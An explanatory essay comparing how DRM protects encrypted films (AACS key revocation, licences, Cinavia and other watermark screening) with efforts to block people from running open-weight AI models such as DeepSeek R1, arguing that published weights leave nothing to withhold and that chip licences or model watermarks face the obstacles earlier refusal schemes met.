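# Why blocking computation on public weights differs from protecting encrypted content

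## How DRM protects a film, and what a published model is

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets the seller of a digital work decide which devices can use it and how. Film studios, streaming services, and sellers of ebooks and games rely on it. The seller encrypts the file, and only devices whose makers have accepted the seller's conditions hold the secret numbers, or keys, that decrypt it. A published AI model, usually called an open-weight model, is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Anyone can download a clear (unencrypted) copy, which needs no key.

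Films and models both cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. If a government or developer considered a published model dangerous, it might want to block computers from running it, much as a Blu-ray player won't play a disc it has no key for. Whether that would work depends on how DRM protects a film and what a published model is.

### From the studio to the screen

Before a streaming service's subscribers can watch a film in a web browser, the service encrypts it with a content key, a secret number that also decrypts it. *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* (Seltzer, 2010), a law-review article on DRM, compares the encrypted film to a random string of ones and zeros. Someone without the key can copy the encrypted film but can't watch it. Guessing the key is also hopeless, because a 128-bit key, the length that Blu-ray uses, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

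The subscriber has paid, so she must be able to use the key. If the service gave it to her, she could make and share unencrypted copies. Sellers therefore put the key in what Seltzer calls a "black box", software or hardware that plays the film without revealing the key or the decrypted file. They then have to guard the box as carefully as the film.

In a browser, the black box is a component called the content decryption module. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a draft web standard, describes how the module gets its keys. In the film file's unencrypted outer wrapping, the browser finds a short block of data that identifies the keys the film needs. A script on the web page passes this block to the module, which turns it into a licence request. The script then sends the request to the service's licence server, which returns a licence containing one or more content keys and often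 rules about their use.

*Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020) explains how Microsoft's Windows Media, an early DRM system, tied each licence to one customer's player. The player generated a public key and a private key, and only the private key could decrypt what the public key had encrypted. The licence server encrypted the licence with the player's public key, so a copied licence was useless on any other machine. Every customer could receive the same encrypted film, and only the small licence differed. The licence's rules might state how many times the customer could play the file, or whether she could burn it to a CD.

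The protection depends on the device's private key staying secret. In Windows Media, a software component hid the key. People occasionally figured out how that component worked, and Microsoft responded by replacing it through ordinary Windows updates.

Once the module has the content key, it decrypts the film and sends the picture to the display. A recorder at the far end of an unprotected cable could capture the decrypted film, so another scheme, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection, checks through a digital handshake whether the receiving device is trustworthy, then encrypts the signal again before sending it down the cable. Under W3C's draft, a key is not usable if its licence has expired or the required output protection is missing. W3C also advises services to use separate keys for streams that need different rules, such as two resolutions of one film. A laptop with weak protection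 may then get only the key to the standard-definition stream.

### Keys from the factory, and how to cancel them

A Blu-ray player may never go online, so it cannot depend on a licence server. Instead, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the DRM scheme on Blu-ray discs, relies on secret device keys put into each player at the factory. AACS LA, whose founders include Disney, Warner, Sony, Intel and Microsoft, licenses the scheme. Its *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) specifies the mechanism. Each disc carries a Media Key Block, which is a table of encrypted numbers. Any player whose keys have not been revoked can apply them to the block to derive the same media key, which it then uses to obtain the film's content key.

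The block exists so that AACS LA can cancel, or revoke, a player. If someone extracts a player's device keys and posts them online, AACS LA issues a new block for future discs, and the leaked keys can't unlock those discs.

AACS LA revokes players using a tree of keys. In a tree for four players, A, B, C and D, each player is at the tip of one branch, and every tip and fork has a key. A player can derive every key in the tree except those on the line from its own tip to the root. To shut out B, AACS LA encrypts the media key under the key at B's tip, which A, C and D can derive but B cannot. Shutting out both A and C takes two encrypted copies of the media key. Each pair of neighbours also has a smaller tree, so AACS LA encrypts one copy under a key in the A–B tree that only B can derive, and the other under a key in the C–D tree that only D can derive. In the real scheme, a player's number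 has 31 bits, which allows about two billion players, and revocation takes an average of 1.28 encryptions per revoked player.

Revocation protects only new discs, because discs already sold carry the old key block and the leaked keys still open them. It can also be slow. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports that the first discs to reject a set of leaked player keys were about to reach shops in May 2007. That was three months after the first of those keys appeared online and more than five months after people began cracking individual discs. The update had already been broken by then. On CITP's analysis, how much copying revocation prevents depends on how long each leaked key stays in use, and part of the delay came from AACS LA's contract with player makers.

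### What the makers of players sign

AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), a later version of that contract, still limits when and how quickly keys can be revoked. AACS LA may revoke keys that someone has cloned, stolen, extracted or made public, and keys that a court or the US National Security Agency orders it to cancel. It may not revoke a maker's keys merely because the maker broke the contract. In most cases the maker has fifteen days to respond and can take a dispute to an arbitrator. A maker that consents can ask for up to ninety more days to repair the players it has already sold. The process is cautious because revoking a key shared by several products may disable all of them, including those of customers who did nothing wrong.

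The contract also governs how makers design their players. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules*, the terms for its PlayReady DRM, separate two kinds of obligation used across the industry. Compliance rules specify how a product must behave, such as where it may send the film. Robustness rules specify how strongly it must protect each of its secrets and functions against tampering.

Seltzer reviewed the licences of several DRM schemes and found their robustness rules nearly identical. Makers must design players to "effectively frustrate" attempts to modify them. The protected path must not contain a switch or jumper that lets an owner turn off the protection, and it must block debuggers, which engineers use to watch software run. These terms exclude open-source players almost by definition, because open-source software is meant to let users change it.

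AACS LA also sets rules for handling the keys. Makers must lock its most sensitive material in a safe, or in an equally secure electronic store, when nobody is using it. A maker must give notice before letting more than three employees per product category see the material. A maker that distributes a component containing a device key outside the permitted channels can owe $8 million. In exchange, the maker gets keys and its product becomes a licensed device. Anti-circumvention law, which forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work, reinforces the contract.

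### The picture has to come out

However well a DRM system is built, it must decrypt the film for the viewer to watch it. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people from an eavesdropper. In DRM, the customer is also the eavesdropper, a point Seltzer takes from the writer Cory Doctorow. No cipher can let customers watch the film while also keeping it from them.

She can therefore record it by pointing a camera at the screen, or by taking the signal from an analog output and digitising it again, a route the industry calls the analog hole. AACS LA has tried to narrow this hole by letting studios flag a film so that a player's analog outputs carry a reduced picture or nothing at all. The flags don't stop her from using a camera. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a decision that Seltzer quotes, a US appeals court named filming a monitor with a camcorder as a way people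 could still lawfully quote from a DVD.

A recording of this kind usually looks worse than the original, but it is unencrypted, so it behaves like any other file on a general-purpose computer. As Anderson points out, copies on such a computer are perfect, and one original can become millions.

### A published model, from download to answer

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use the term "open-weight" only for models whose weights the public can download and freely modify and fine-tune. Fine-tuning is further training that changes some or all of the weights. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because developers often withhold the training data and much of the code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run it.

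One example of a published model is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Newer models have overtaken it but are distributed in the same way. R1 has about 671 billion weights, which anyone can download from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. By July 2025, the site hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models alone. The R1 download contains the weights, split over many files, along with a small file that lists the model's dimensions and another that lists its vocabulary.

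DeepSeek distributes R1 in a format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, size and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Another common format, GGUF, stores a model together with its settings. It is popular on home computers, usually with quantized weights, which are stored with fewer bits each to save memory. Many older models come as checkpoint files from PyTorch, a software library widely used for training. All three formats have public layouts, and none needs a key. A program that follows the layout can read every weight, change any of them and save the result as a new model.

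Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. The program first copies the model's weights into memory. It then splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. For R1, each list has 7,168 numbers. The lists pass through R1's 61 layers in order, and in each layer the program multiplies them by tables of weights.

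The arithmetic is simple multiplication and addition. With inputs 4 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1, the output is 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 1. A table with thousands of rows of weights gives thousands of such outputs, and this operation is called matrix multiplication. Between these multiplications, the program applies some simple functions. It also blends in information from earlier tokens, mostly through more matrix multiplication. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, because most of its layers contain many alternative blocks and use only a few of them each time.

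After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 rounds.

At no stage does the program have to contact DeepSeek or prove what it is. Open-source programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM can do the work, on chips from several manufacturers, and they can do it with the network cable unplugged. (A developer can also deliver weights in encrypted form, but then it has not published them as DeepSeek published R1.)

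A model's publisher also has nothing like a new Media Key Block to send out later. Özcan and her colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button" because, once the weights are public, people can copy and share them indefinitely and can fine-tune away the built-in safeguards at little cost. If DeepSeek took R1 off Hugging Face, the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

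A player cannot show an encrypted film without the content key, but a computer needs only R1's files and enough memory to run the model.

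## Withholding a key compared with forbidding a computation

There are two ways to keep a machine from using a file. Withholding leaves the machine without something the task requires, such as a number, a component or a piece of code. For example, a computer may hold an encrypted film but not the content key. Forbidding makes the machine block a task even though it has everything the task requires. For example, an office computer may have a complete game on its disk and enough power to run it, but a program installed by the employer detects games and stops them from opening.

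A task was only forbidden if the machine could do it once its owner removed every check. The office computer would then run the game. Removing the checks doesn't help when something the task needs has been withheld, so a computer without the content key still couldn't show the film.

The argument that DRM can't block published models depends on this difference. Here, blocking a model means using a technical barrier to stop people from running it while leaving their machines free for other work.

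1. DRM's core technique is withholding.
2. Published weights leave nothing to withhold.
3. So any block on a published model must work by making machines refuse to run it.
4. To refuse a model, a machine must recognise it.
5. Whoever wants the block must also control enough of the machines that could run the model.

Therefore DRM's core technique does not transfer to published models. This follows from the first three premises alone. The other two state what blocking a computation would require instead, and the following sections test them.

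### Does DRM work by withholding?

DRM forbids as well as withholds. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, lists what a DRM system has to do. It must stop the customer from removing the encryption and passing the file on, and from cloning the player onto another machine. It must also make the customer obey the licence, and keep the licence's rules attached to the file. Enforcing a rule such as "play once" is forbidding, because after the first showing the player still has the film and may still have the key, but will not play the film again.

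A studio can count on that refusal because a maker that won't sign the contract gets no keys. That maker can build a player with no rules in it, but the player can't show an encrypted film.

*Copyright and DRM* describes how software companies in the 1980s tried, with poor results, to stop unauthorised copies from running without withholding any of the program. Many programs checked for a dongle, a small device attached to the computer, or for a specially prepared disk, and stopped if they didn't find it. The customer already had the whole program, so hobbyists could remove the checks. They did this for sport and competed to put unprotected copies online soon after each launch. Protection worked when companies withheld some critical code by keeping it where the customer couldn't copy it, such as inside the dongle, on a licence server or, later, in the cloud.

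Biddle and colleagues thought tying a program to one machine should be easier than protecting a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while a film player must also keep secrets. Yet they observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by then.

They also point out that a general-purpose device with DRM can still play every clear copy its owner finds, as well as the seller's protected works. Installing such DRM therefore leaves the device able to do everything it could do before. This is good evidence for the first premise. Making players reject clear copies requires something different, such as a detector for hidden marks. DRM does include refusals, but they apply only to devices that have accepted the rules in order to get keys.

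### An encrypted film, a clear copy and a model

A person might own a computer whose maker has signed no DRM contract and have three files: an encrypted film, an unencrypted copy of it that someone else made, and a published model.

| | Encrypted film | Clear copy of the film | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer lacks | The content key | Nothing | Nothing, if it has enough memory and arithmetic |
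| Result if the owner removes every check | The film stays unwatchable | The film plays | The model runs |
| Source of the first clear copy | None yet | Someone who recorded the film or broke its protection | The developer |

A model with public weights is like a decrypted copy of a film. The studio still has the content key and can still revoke players, but neither affects someone who has the decrypted copy. DeepSeek is in a similar position with R1, except that it released the unencrypted weights itself.

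Inference also needs software, but withholding it would not stop people from running public weights, because open-source programs can do the job. Companies that sell ordinary software can effectively deter unlicensed use by withholding updates. According to *Copyright and DRM*, running unlicensed software came to look crazy once Microsoft began issuing regular security fixes in 2003. A developer can likewise withhold its next model, which people may badly want, but the weights they already have will keep producing answers of the same quality.

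Chips are a better candidate. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to control AI through its hardware, calls these export controls the hardware-level enforcement mechanism most fully in operation. They withhold something the computation needs, since a company without a suitable chip can't do it. But the chip is part of the computer rather than the model, so a shortage affects harmless models as much as R1, and a company that obtains the chip can run R1 or any other model that fits on it. The second premise is therefore true in a narrower form, that once a model's weights are published, nothing is left to withhold that would stop that model and spare the others. How far a chip shortage limits the use of large models depends on how much hardware they need.

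A government could also act before publication. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay defending the plan, explains that the plan would stop big companies from producing new open-weight models after 2030 but would not try to hunt down existing ones, which include R1. Plan A thus withholds whole models, which is possible while their developers have the only copies.

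### How one clear copy can supply everyone

A single clear copy of a film matters because other people can copy it. Biddle and colleagues gave the best-known account of this. By "darknet" they meant the networks and technologies people use to share digital works, including file-sharing services and discs copied for friends. (The word now more often refers to hidden websites.) Their argument starts from three assumptions:

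- Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first assumption doesn't require most customers to know anything about DRM. It requires only that one expert defeat the protection, or that one copy leak before the seller applies it. Anyone who receives an unprotected copy can then make copies for others. If every holder gave the film to one new person a day, one copy would become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, in thirty days.

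Real sharing is much less even. Biddle and colleagues cite measurements of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, in which a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files. Those computers were obvious targets for lawyers. Biddle and colleagues expected that legal action might close the large public networks, but that groups of friends would keep sharing privately. Since people belong to several groups, a popular film could still spread from one group to the next.

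*DarkNet* (2002), a post on a Princeton blog, sums up the danger to the seller as "break once, infringe anywhere". Where file sharing is widespread, copy prevention has to be perfect, and there is little hope that it can be. The post adds that independent security experts had agreed on this for some years, and that the paper it discusses drew attention partly because its authors worked for Microsoft, which had until then supported DRM.

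The paper concludes that how well DRM works depends on how easily copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective if an unprotected copy could instantly reach everyone who wanted it, while even weak DRM would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because a copy made in one group would never reach the others. Most real cases lie in between, where slow connections or poor search tools slow the spread of copies. It advises sellers to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, since stronger DRM makes the paid version less useful than the free one.

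Conditions are about as bad as they could be for anyone trying to block computation on a published model. The developer supplies an unencrypted copy, so nobody has to break any encryption. The model is also easier to download than its size suggests. In 2002, most users of file-sharing networks had 56-kilobit modems, which would have taken nearly eight days to download a 4.7-gigabyte DVD. R1's 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, take about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection.

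Biddle and colleagues list five things that a darknet needs: a way for works to enter it, a network to carry them, a way to search for them, storage, and devices that can play them. Most efforts against copying are aimed at removing one of these. DRM is meant to keep works from entering. The lawsuits against Napster, an early music-sharing service, targeted its central search index, and its users left as the index shrank. A published model is already in circulation, and Hugging Face lawfully provides the network, search and storage. Courts or governments might act against that site, but a technical block on running the model has to work on the devices.

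### Is the difference only one of timing?

One objection to this comparison is that DRM hasn't kept unencrypted copies of films off the internet either. If someone eventually makes an unencrypted copy of every popular film, DRM only delays the situation that a published model is in from its first day.

The objection is right that once an unencrypted copy gets out, the studio's encryption does nothing to stop people playing it. But delay is a large part of what DRM provides. Biddle and colleagues estimated that the DRM systems of their day typically protected works for months to years, though they warned that these works had attracted little interest and that people could get most of them unprotected anyway. Even a short delay helps a studio that makes much of its money soon after release, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights gets no delay at all.

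Withholding a key and forbidding a computation also differ in how they affect manufacturers that don't cooperate. A factory that ignores the Blu-ray scheme makes players that can't show encrypted discs, but a factory that ignored a rule against running R1 would make chips that still run it. The studio therefore needs compliance only from companies that have asked it for keys. Anyone trying to block R1 needs compliance from every company whose chips can run the model, including companies that want nothing in return.

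DRM's record with encrypted films is therefore a poor guide to how well a block on a published model would work. Attempts to stop players from accepting unencrypted copies are a much closer precedent, because the player already had everything it needed to play the film, just as a computer with public weights has everything it needs to run the model.

### Making machines refuse

With nothing specific to the model left to withhold, a block has to keep machines from running it, as the third premise states. (A law could instead punish people who run it, but that would only deter them, and the machine would still work.) In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, Doctorow (2011) explained why this kind of request sounds easier than it is. A regulator can ban hands-free phones from cars, and the result is still a car. Programs are not separable features like that,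 and Doctorow said nobody knows how to build a computer that does everything except run spreadsheets. The closest approximation is a complete computer with added software that monitors its owner and overrides her.

Games consoles and iPhones run only signed code, meaning programs that carry a cryptographic mark of the maker's approval. This is an allowlist, a rule under which only listed items can run. Doctorow's point still holds for open computers, whose owners expect to run whatever they like, but consoles and phones show that refusal can work when one company controls the device and its customers accept a machine that runs fewer programs.

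*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, should load a model only if it has a safety certificate. A reply compares this with Apple's chips, which block software that Apple hasn't signed. Unlike a content key, which is needed for decryption, the certificate isn't used in any of the model's multiplications. A GPU without the check would run the model perfectly well, so the proposal clearly forbids a computation rather than withholding a key.

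### What chip controls share with DRM

Most proposals for controlling AI chips do not restrict which models the chips can run. They are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines as ways to advance AI policy goals through functions built into the hardware. Some only report information, such as a chip's workload or location. Others, which most resemble DRM, require a licence before the chip will work at full speed.

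In an essay, Rohlf (2024) calls enforcing US export controls through chips "conceptually very similar" to DRM in its design, enforcement and implementation. An authority would sign a licence, and the GPU would verify it before doing the authorised work, then report its usage to whoever granted the licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives an example of such a licence, which allows one particular chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under six days at two billion cycles a second. In another scheme that Ansari reviews, a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its performance.

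The resemblance is strongest in guarding the device, since a film player and a licensed chip both sit in the hands of someone who may want to defeat them. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating a chip control should grow with the number of chips. An attacker who finds a software flaw shared by all the chips can unlock them all at little extra cost, but if each chip has its own secret that takes special equipment to extract, the attacker must repeat the extraction for every chip. Biddle and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for DRM, calling a system weak if knowledge gained from breaking one player could open all the others. Their example was the encryption on DVDs.

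Supporters of chip controls also draw on these precedents. CNAS (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites the iPhone's lock on unauthorised apps and the security chips that many video games rely on. Rohlf grants that the iPhone's protected processor has largely resisted attack in recent years, but expects a state trying to escape export controls to spend far more on an attack than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

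The comparison with encrypted content gets a good deal right about tampering, licences and the cost of an attack, but it is weaker on what the licence does. A content key is an input to the calculation that decrypts a film, so the film can't be recovered without it. A chip licence only gives permission, because the chip already has all its circuits and would work if every check were removed. One design in Ansari's survey tries to make the checks hard to remove by spreading about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block counts down an allowance and halts the circuit it guards when the allowance reaches zero. Ansari rates such off-switches as still needing research and development.

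The licence also applies to the chip, whatever model the owner loads. A chip with a valid licence would run R1 as readily as a medical model, and without one it would be nearly useless for both. This can suit an export control, which aims to keep computing power from certain buyers, but it can't block one model and spare the rest. Ansari describes seven enforcement mechanisms and mentions refusing particular models in only one, the power of cloud companies to turn away customers, which doesn't affect people who own their chips.

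A licence tied to a model would be closer to DRM. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how to ensure that code and weights run only with a licence verified on the chip. A developer could use such a system for a model it hasn't released yet. It would come too late for R1, because people already have copies they can run on any capable chip that doesn't require a licence.

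## Earlier attempts to block copies that were not encrypted

Encryption doesn't protect unencrypted copies, so record companies, film studios and central banks have tried marking recordings, films and banknotes so that devices would block them. A device that detects the mark stops playing, copying or editing the item, much as a computer would have to stop running R1.

### Marks and the devices that look for them

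*What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, Godwin's primer for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes three kinds of mark. A label is attached to the work, like a copyright notice paper-clipped to a document. A watermark is a change hidden in the work itself, such as a faint sound added to a song. For a fingerprint, software computes an identifier from features of the unaltered work, such as a song's tempo, and looks it up in a database.

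A label is easy to read but also easy to remove. A watermark should be harder to remove, but it has to be imperceptible to the audience, reliably detectable by machines, and impossible to remove without spoiling the work. Godwin doubted that any watermark could meet all three requirements. If a studio can add a mark without anyone noticing, a pirate may be able to remove it just as discreetly. Compression makes this worse because formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that people can't hear, and an inaudible watermark is one of those sounds.

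Even a perfect watermark blocks nothing unless devices check for it. *Copyright and DRM* describes a scheme developed for DVDs in which the studio picks a random number X for each disc and applies a one-way function h, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The studio hides h(h(X)) in the film as a watermark. A player that finds the watermark stops unless it also receives h(X), which it checks by applying h and comparing the result with the watermark. A programme that viewers may copy once comes with X itself. The recorder computes h(X) and writes only that to the new disc, so the copy will play, but nobody can copy it again without recovering X from h(X). Forging h(X) is very hard, but a player that doesn't look for the watermark will play a copy without it.

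Players already in people's homes don't check for copy-protection marks. Godwin saw three ways to deal with them, each with drawbacks. The industry could leave old devices alone and accept the loophole, make everyone buy new ones, or release new works in a form that only new devices can play. He thought the problem went away only when a new medium arrived, as happened with DVDs.

### Screening music: SDMI

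Music CDs carried no encryption, and by the late 1990s people were turning them into MP3 files and sharing the files. In response, music, electronics and software companies formed the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) at the end of 1998. They planned for record companies to put a watermark in new recordings and for portable players built to SDMI's specification to screen each song before accepting it.

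The mark was to have a robust part that survived compression and a fragile part that did not. A player that found only the robust part could reject the song, because the missing fragile part suggested that someone had compressed it, probably to share it. Songs with no mark would still play, because many unmarked CDs already existed.

Only companies that chose to follow the specification had to screen files. Other companies were already selling MP3 players that accepted every file, and a customer who had one gained nothing by replacing it with one that rejected some.

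In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to try to defeat its proposed technologies, including four watermarks. Researchers from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four watermarks in less than three weeks without unacceptably damaging the sound. Godwin notes that the researchers had less information than a real infringer would have, and that they thought a moderately skilled attacker could do the same.

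The Princeton professor Edward Felten then faced threats of legal action if he discussed the results, according to *Cinavia DRM* (Ganesh, 2012), a technology journalist's account of a later watermark. The digital-rights group EFF (2003) counted this among the cases in which US anti-circumvention law had discouraged research. The team presented its paper anyway in 2001. SDMI suspended its work in May 2001, after its members failed to agree on a screening technology.

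Godwin also pointed out that in every watermarking system proposed at the time, anyone who knew enough to read the mark could easily work out how to remove it. A screening scheme needs a detector in every player, so millions of customers would have owned a device containing the information needed to read the mark.

### The broadcast flag

American television stations broadcast digital programmes unencrypted, so that any receiver could show them. Film studios feared that viewers would put the programmes online. In November 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule based on a label called the broadcast flag, which a station could send with a programme.

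The rule required any device with a demodulator, the component that recovers the digital programme from the received signal, to check for the flag. If the device found one, it had to protect the programme with a technology from an approved list before passing it to a recorder or computer, or else send it through a connection the owner couldn't reach to another device that would protect it. Equipment that could read the protected programme had to include the same technology. The tuner therefore had to block the programme only where it would otherwise have left unencrypted, and ordinary DRM would protect it after that.

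On paper, this duty was much stronger than SDMI's because it bound every company selling such receivers in the United States from July 2005. Some companies prepared early. *HP Pulls Out Big Guns To Fight Piracy* (Hachman, 2004) reported that Hewlett-Packard would enforce the flag in its new home entertainment computer and some other devices.

Receivers already sold would ignore the flag and keep working. Godwin also expected the rule to keep expanding, because a rule for tuners is pointless without rules for the recorders connected to them, and then for computers and their software. Each extension leaves out other devices through which programmes can leak. He concluded that a fully effective rule would require redesigning practically every device that could capture or copy video.

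Nobody found out whether he was right, because a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *American Library Association v. FCC* in May 2005, eight weeks before the duty was to begin. The court held that Congress had given the FCC authority over broadcasting, but not over what a receiver does with a programme once the transmission is complete. Congress never supplied that authority, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011. The case shows that a regulator may need new legislation before it can tell manufacturers what their machines must block, though it provides little evidence about whether detectors work.

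### Cinavia

Cinavia is an inaudible watermark in film soundtracks. Its developer, Verance, had also taken part in the SDMI contest. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks*, a paper for film engineers, explains that studios add the mark in post-production, before a film reaches cinemas. Some Blu-ray releases also carry it.

Different versions of the mark identify different sources. When a Blu-ray player detects the version meant for home discs, it checks whether the film came from a disc with AACS encryption. A genuine disc has both the mark and the encryption, so the player mutes the sound of a copy that has only the mark. The cinema version should never be played at home, so a player that detects it stops the film.

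The detector worked when Ganesh tried it on a PlayStation 3. Clear copies of two Blu-ray films lost their sound, one within a minute and the other after more than twenty minutes. A noisy clip of a third film, apparently recorded in a cinema with a camcorder and microphone, stopped within seconds. The watermark had survived being played through loudspeakers and recorded again, which encryption cannot do.

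Getting detectors into players took years. AACS LA approved the watermark for use on discs in February 2006, according to Widescreen Review (2007). But its interim rules for player makers did not include the watermark, and CDRinfo's *Audio Watermark Licensing Started For Blu-Ray and HD DVD* reported that no disc yet used it, although Universal, Sony Pictures and Microsoft had taken licences. The detection requirement took effect on 1 February 2012. Ganesh understood it to cover only models submitted for licensing after that date, so shops could keep selling older designs. In *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017), Philips told customers that the requirement applied to all Blu-ray players from that month and promised updates to add the detector to earlier ones.

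Studios could extend the duty through other contracts. A clause in Law Insider's *Secure Video Paths Sample Clauses* gives a video service two years to require detection in new devices that play both Blu-ray discs and the service's high-definition films. Ganesh put the expense at $10,000 to $300,000 a year for each maker. Makers accepted it because they couldn't sell Blu-ray players without AACS keys.

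That leverage does not work on companies that don't need the keys. Ganesh pointed out that an unencrypted copy plays with full sound on a computer or a $40 media player, neither of which has a detector. He thought Cinavia stopped only one rare kind of piracy, in which someone buys a counterfeit disc believing it is genuine. Ganesh was campaigning for people who back up their own discs, and he had no figures on how much copying the mark prevented, but his point about other devices holds without them.

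Cinavia can also interfere with lawful uses. Cinavia's *How can I use professional content in my own home movies* warns that players may interrupt home recordings containing clips from professional films, and suggests playing ten minutes of unrelated video between such recordings. A detector can also mistake an unmarked recording for a marked one. *Copyright and DRM* gives the example of a player refusing to play a parent's video of a child's birthday party. If ten million players each played 100 home recordings a year and the detector was wrong only once in 10,000 times, owners would lose the sound 100,000 times a year.

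The watermark has outlasted many predictions of its uselessness. AACS LA's 2022 contract still has provisions for studios that license it from Verance.

### Banknotes

The company Digimarc first sold its watermarks to picture owners and searched the web for marked images for them. It later licensed the technology to central banks, which build the mark into the design of their notes. *Copyright and DRM* reports that euro notes contain the mark, that recent equipment won't scan or copy them, and that image editors including Photoshop and PaintShop Pro won't process marked images. Colour copiers can also detect a visible pattern of small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed on euro notes in 2002.

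Makers of image editors had no obligation like the one in the Blu-ray contract. A group of central banks supplied the detection software, and companies adopted it voluntarily. Adobe acknowledged in 2004 that it had added the software to Photoshop. Manufacturers had helped governments against forgers before. From the 1980s, Xerox and Canon built colour copiers that help investigators trace forgeries by printing a barely visible pattern of yellow dots, repeated about 150 times on an A4 page. They apparently did so under a secret agreement with one or more governments, and the public learned of it from a Dutch court case in 2004.

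An older scanner or an image editor without the detector processes a banknote like any other picture. The European Central Bank still withdraws hundreds of thousands of counterfeit notes a year, so serious forgers evidently still succeed. The detectors mostly hinder people who might casually try to copy money on an office copier, and nobody knows how many forgeries they prevent. They have stayed in use for more than twenty years partly because they inconvenience almost no customers. Hardly anyone buys a copier to copy money, so a manufacturer that adds the detector loses few sales to one that doesn't.

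### Refusing every unmarked copy

All of these schemes used, or would have used, a blocklist. The device accepts everything except what it recognises as forbidden, so a song, film or banknote image without a recognisable mark gets through. Godwin reports that some critics of watermarking argued it could work only if players accepted marked works and refused all others.

In *If Piracy Is the Problem, Is DRM the Answer?* (2003), Haber, Horne and colleagues started from the darknet that Biddle and colleagues had described. Haber and colleagues argued that DRM could stop piracy by technical means only if devices used an allowlist, processing only works under DRM's control. They thought the obstacles to selling such devices might be insurmountable, and that competing with pirates would probably do more good.

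A player that accepted only approved recordings would reject a wedding video or a local band's recording until somebody approved it, along with every disc and file its owner had already collected.

### When refusal worked

| | SDMI | Broadcast flag | Cinavia | Banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Watermark in new recordings | Label sent with a programme | Watermark in the soundtrack | Marks in the printed design |
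| Who had to look for it | Makers that chose to follow SDMI | All makers of US digital receivers | Makers that needed AACS keys | Nobody, but leading makers agreed to |
| Devices that would ignore it | Ordinary MP3 players | Receivers already sold | Computers and cheap media players | Older scanners, other editors |
| Outcome | Suspended in 2001 | Struck down in 2005 | Still in the AACS contract in 2022 | Still in use |

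Cinavia and banknote detection survived, and both had advantages that SDMI lacked. Their marks were in the work before the public received it, whereas the public already had a huge number of CDs without SDMI's mark. They also involved a manageable number of hardware and software makers. Central banks could achieve much by persuading the main producers of copiers and image editors, and AACS LA already had a contract with every licensed maker of Blu-ray players.

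A binding requirement helped Cinavia, because few manufacturers would otherwise have paid to make their players less useful. Banknote detection succeeded without one because manufacturers had little to lose by agreeing to it. A requirement therefore matters most when customers would prefer a device without the restriction. The broadcast flag requirement covered an entire national market, but the agency that imposed it lacked the power to do so.

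The most important condition for refusal to work is that users have little reason to switch devices. Cinavia had a limited group of device makers, an enforceable contract and a mark that survived recording in a cinema, but anyone could watch an unencrypted copy on a $40 box. Refusal worked best for banknotes, which few people wanted to copy.

### Applying the conditions to published weights

R1 fails the first condition because nobody can add a mark to copies people have already downloaded. But a developer could watermark its next model before releasing it, and Godwin's requirements would apply fairly directly. The mark must not make the model's answers noticeably worse, a machine must be able to detect it, and removing it must ruin the model or cost a great deal.

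Hiding the mark looks like the easiest part, since even one in a million of R1's weights is 671,000 numbers, plenty for an identifying pattern. Keeping it there is harder because, just as an audio watermark has to survive MP3 compression, a model's watermark would have to survive quantization and the fine-tuning that users do for ordinary reasons. Every machine meant to refuse the model would also need a detector, which people could study. If a model's watermark shares the weakness Godwin found in the audio systems of his day, distributing the detector would help people remove the mark.

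The developer also has to be willing to mark the model. A developer that already thinks its model is dangerous can keep the weights private, which is far more effective. Marking is mainly a precaution in case someone discovers a danger after release. A government could require marks by law, but a developer outside its jurisdiction could still publish an unmarked model, and a blocklist that relied on marks would not block it.

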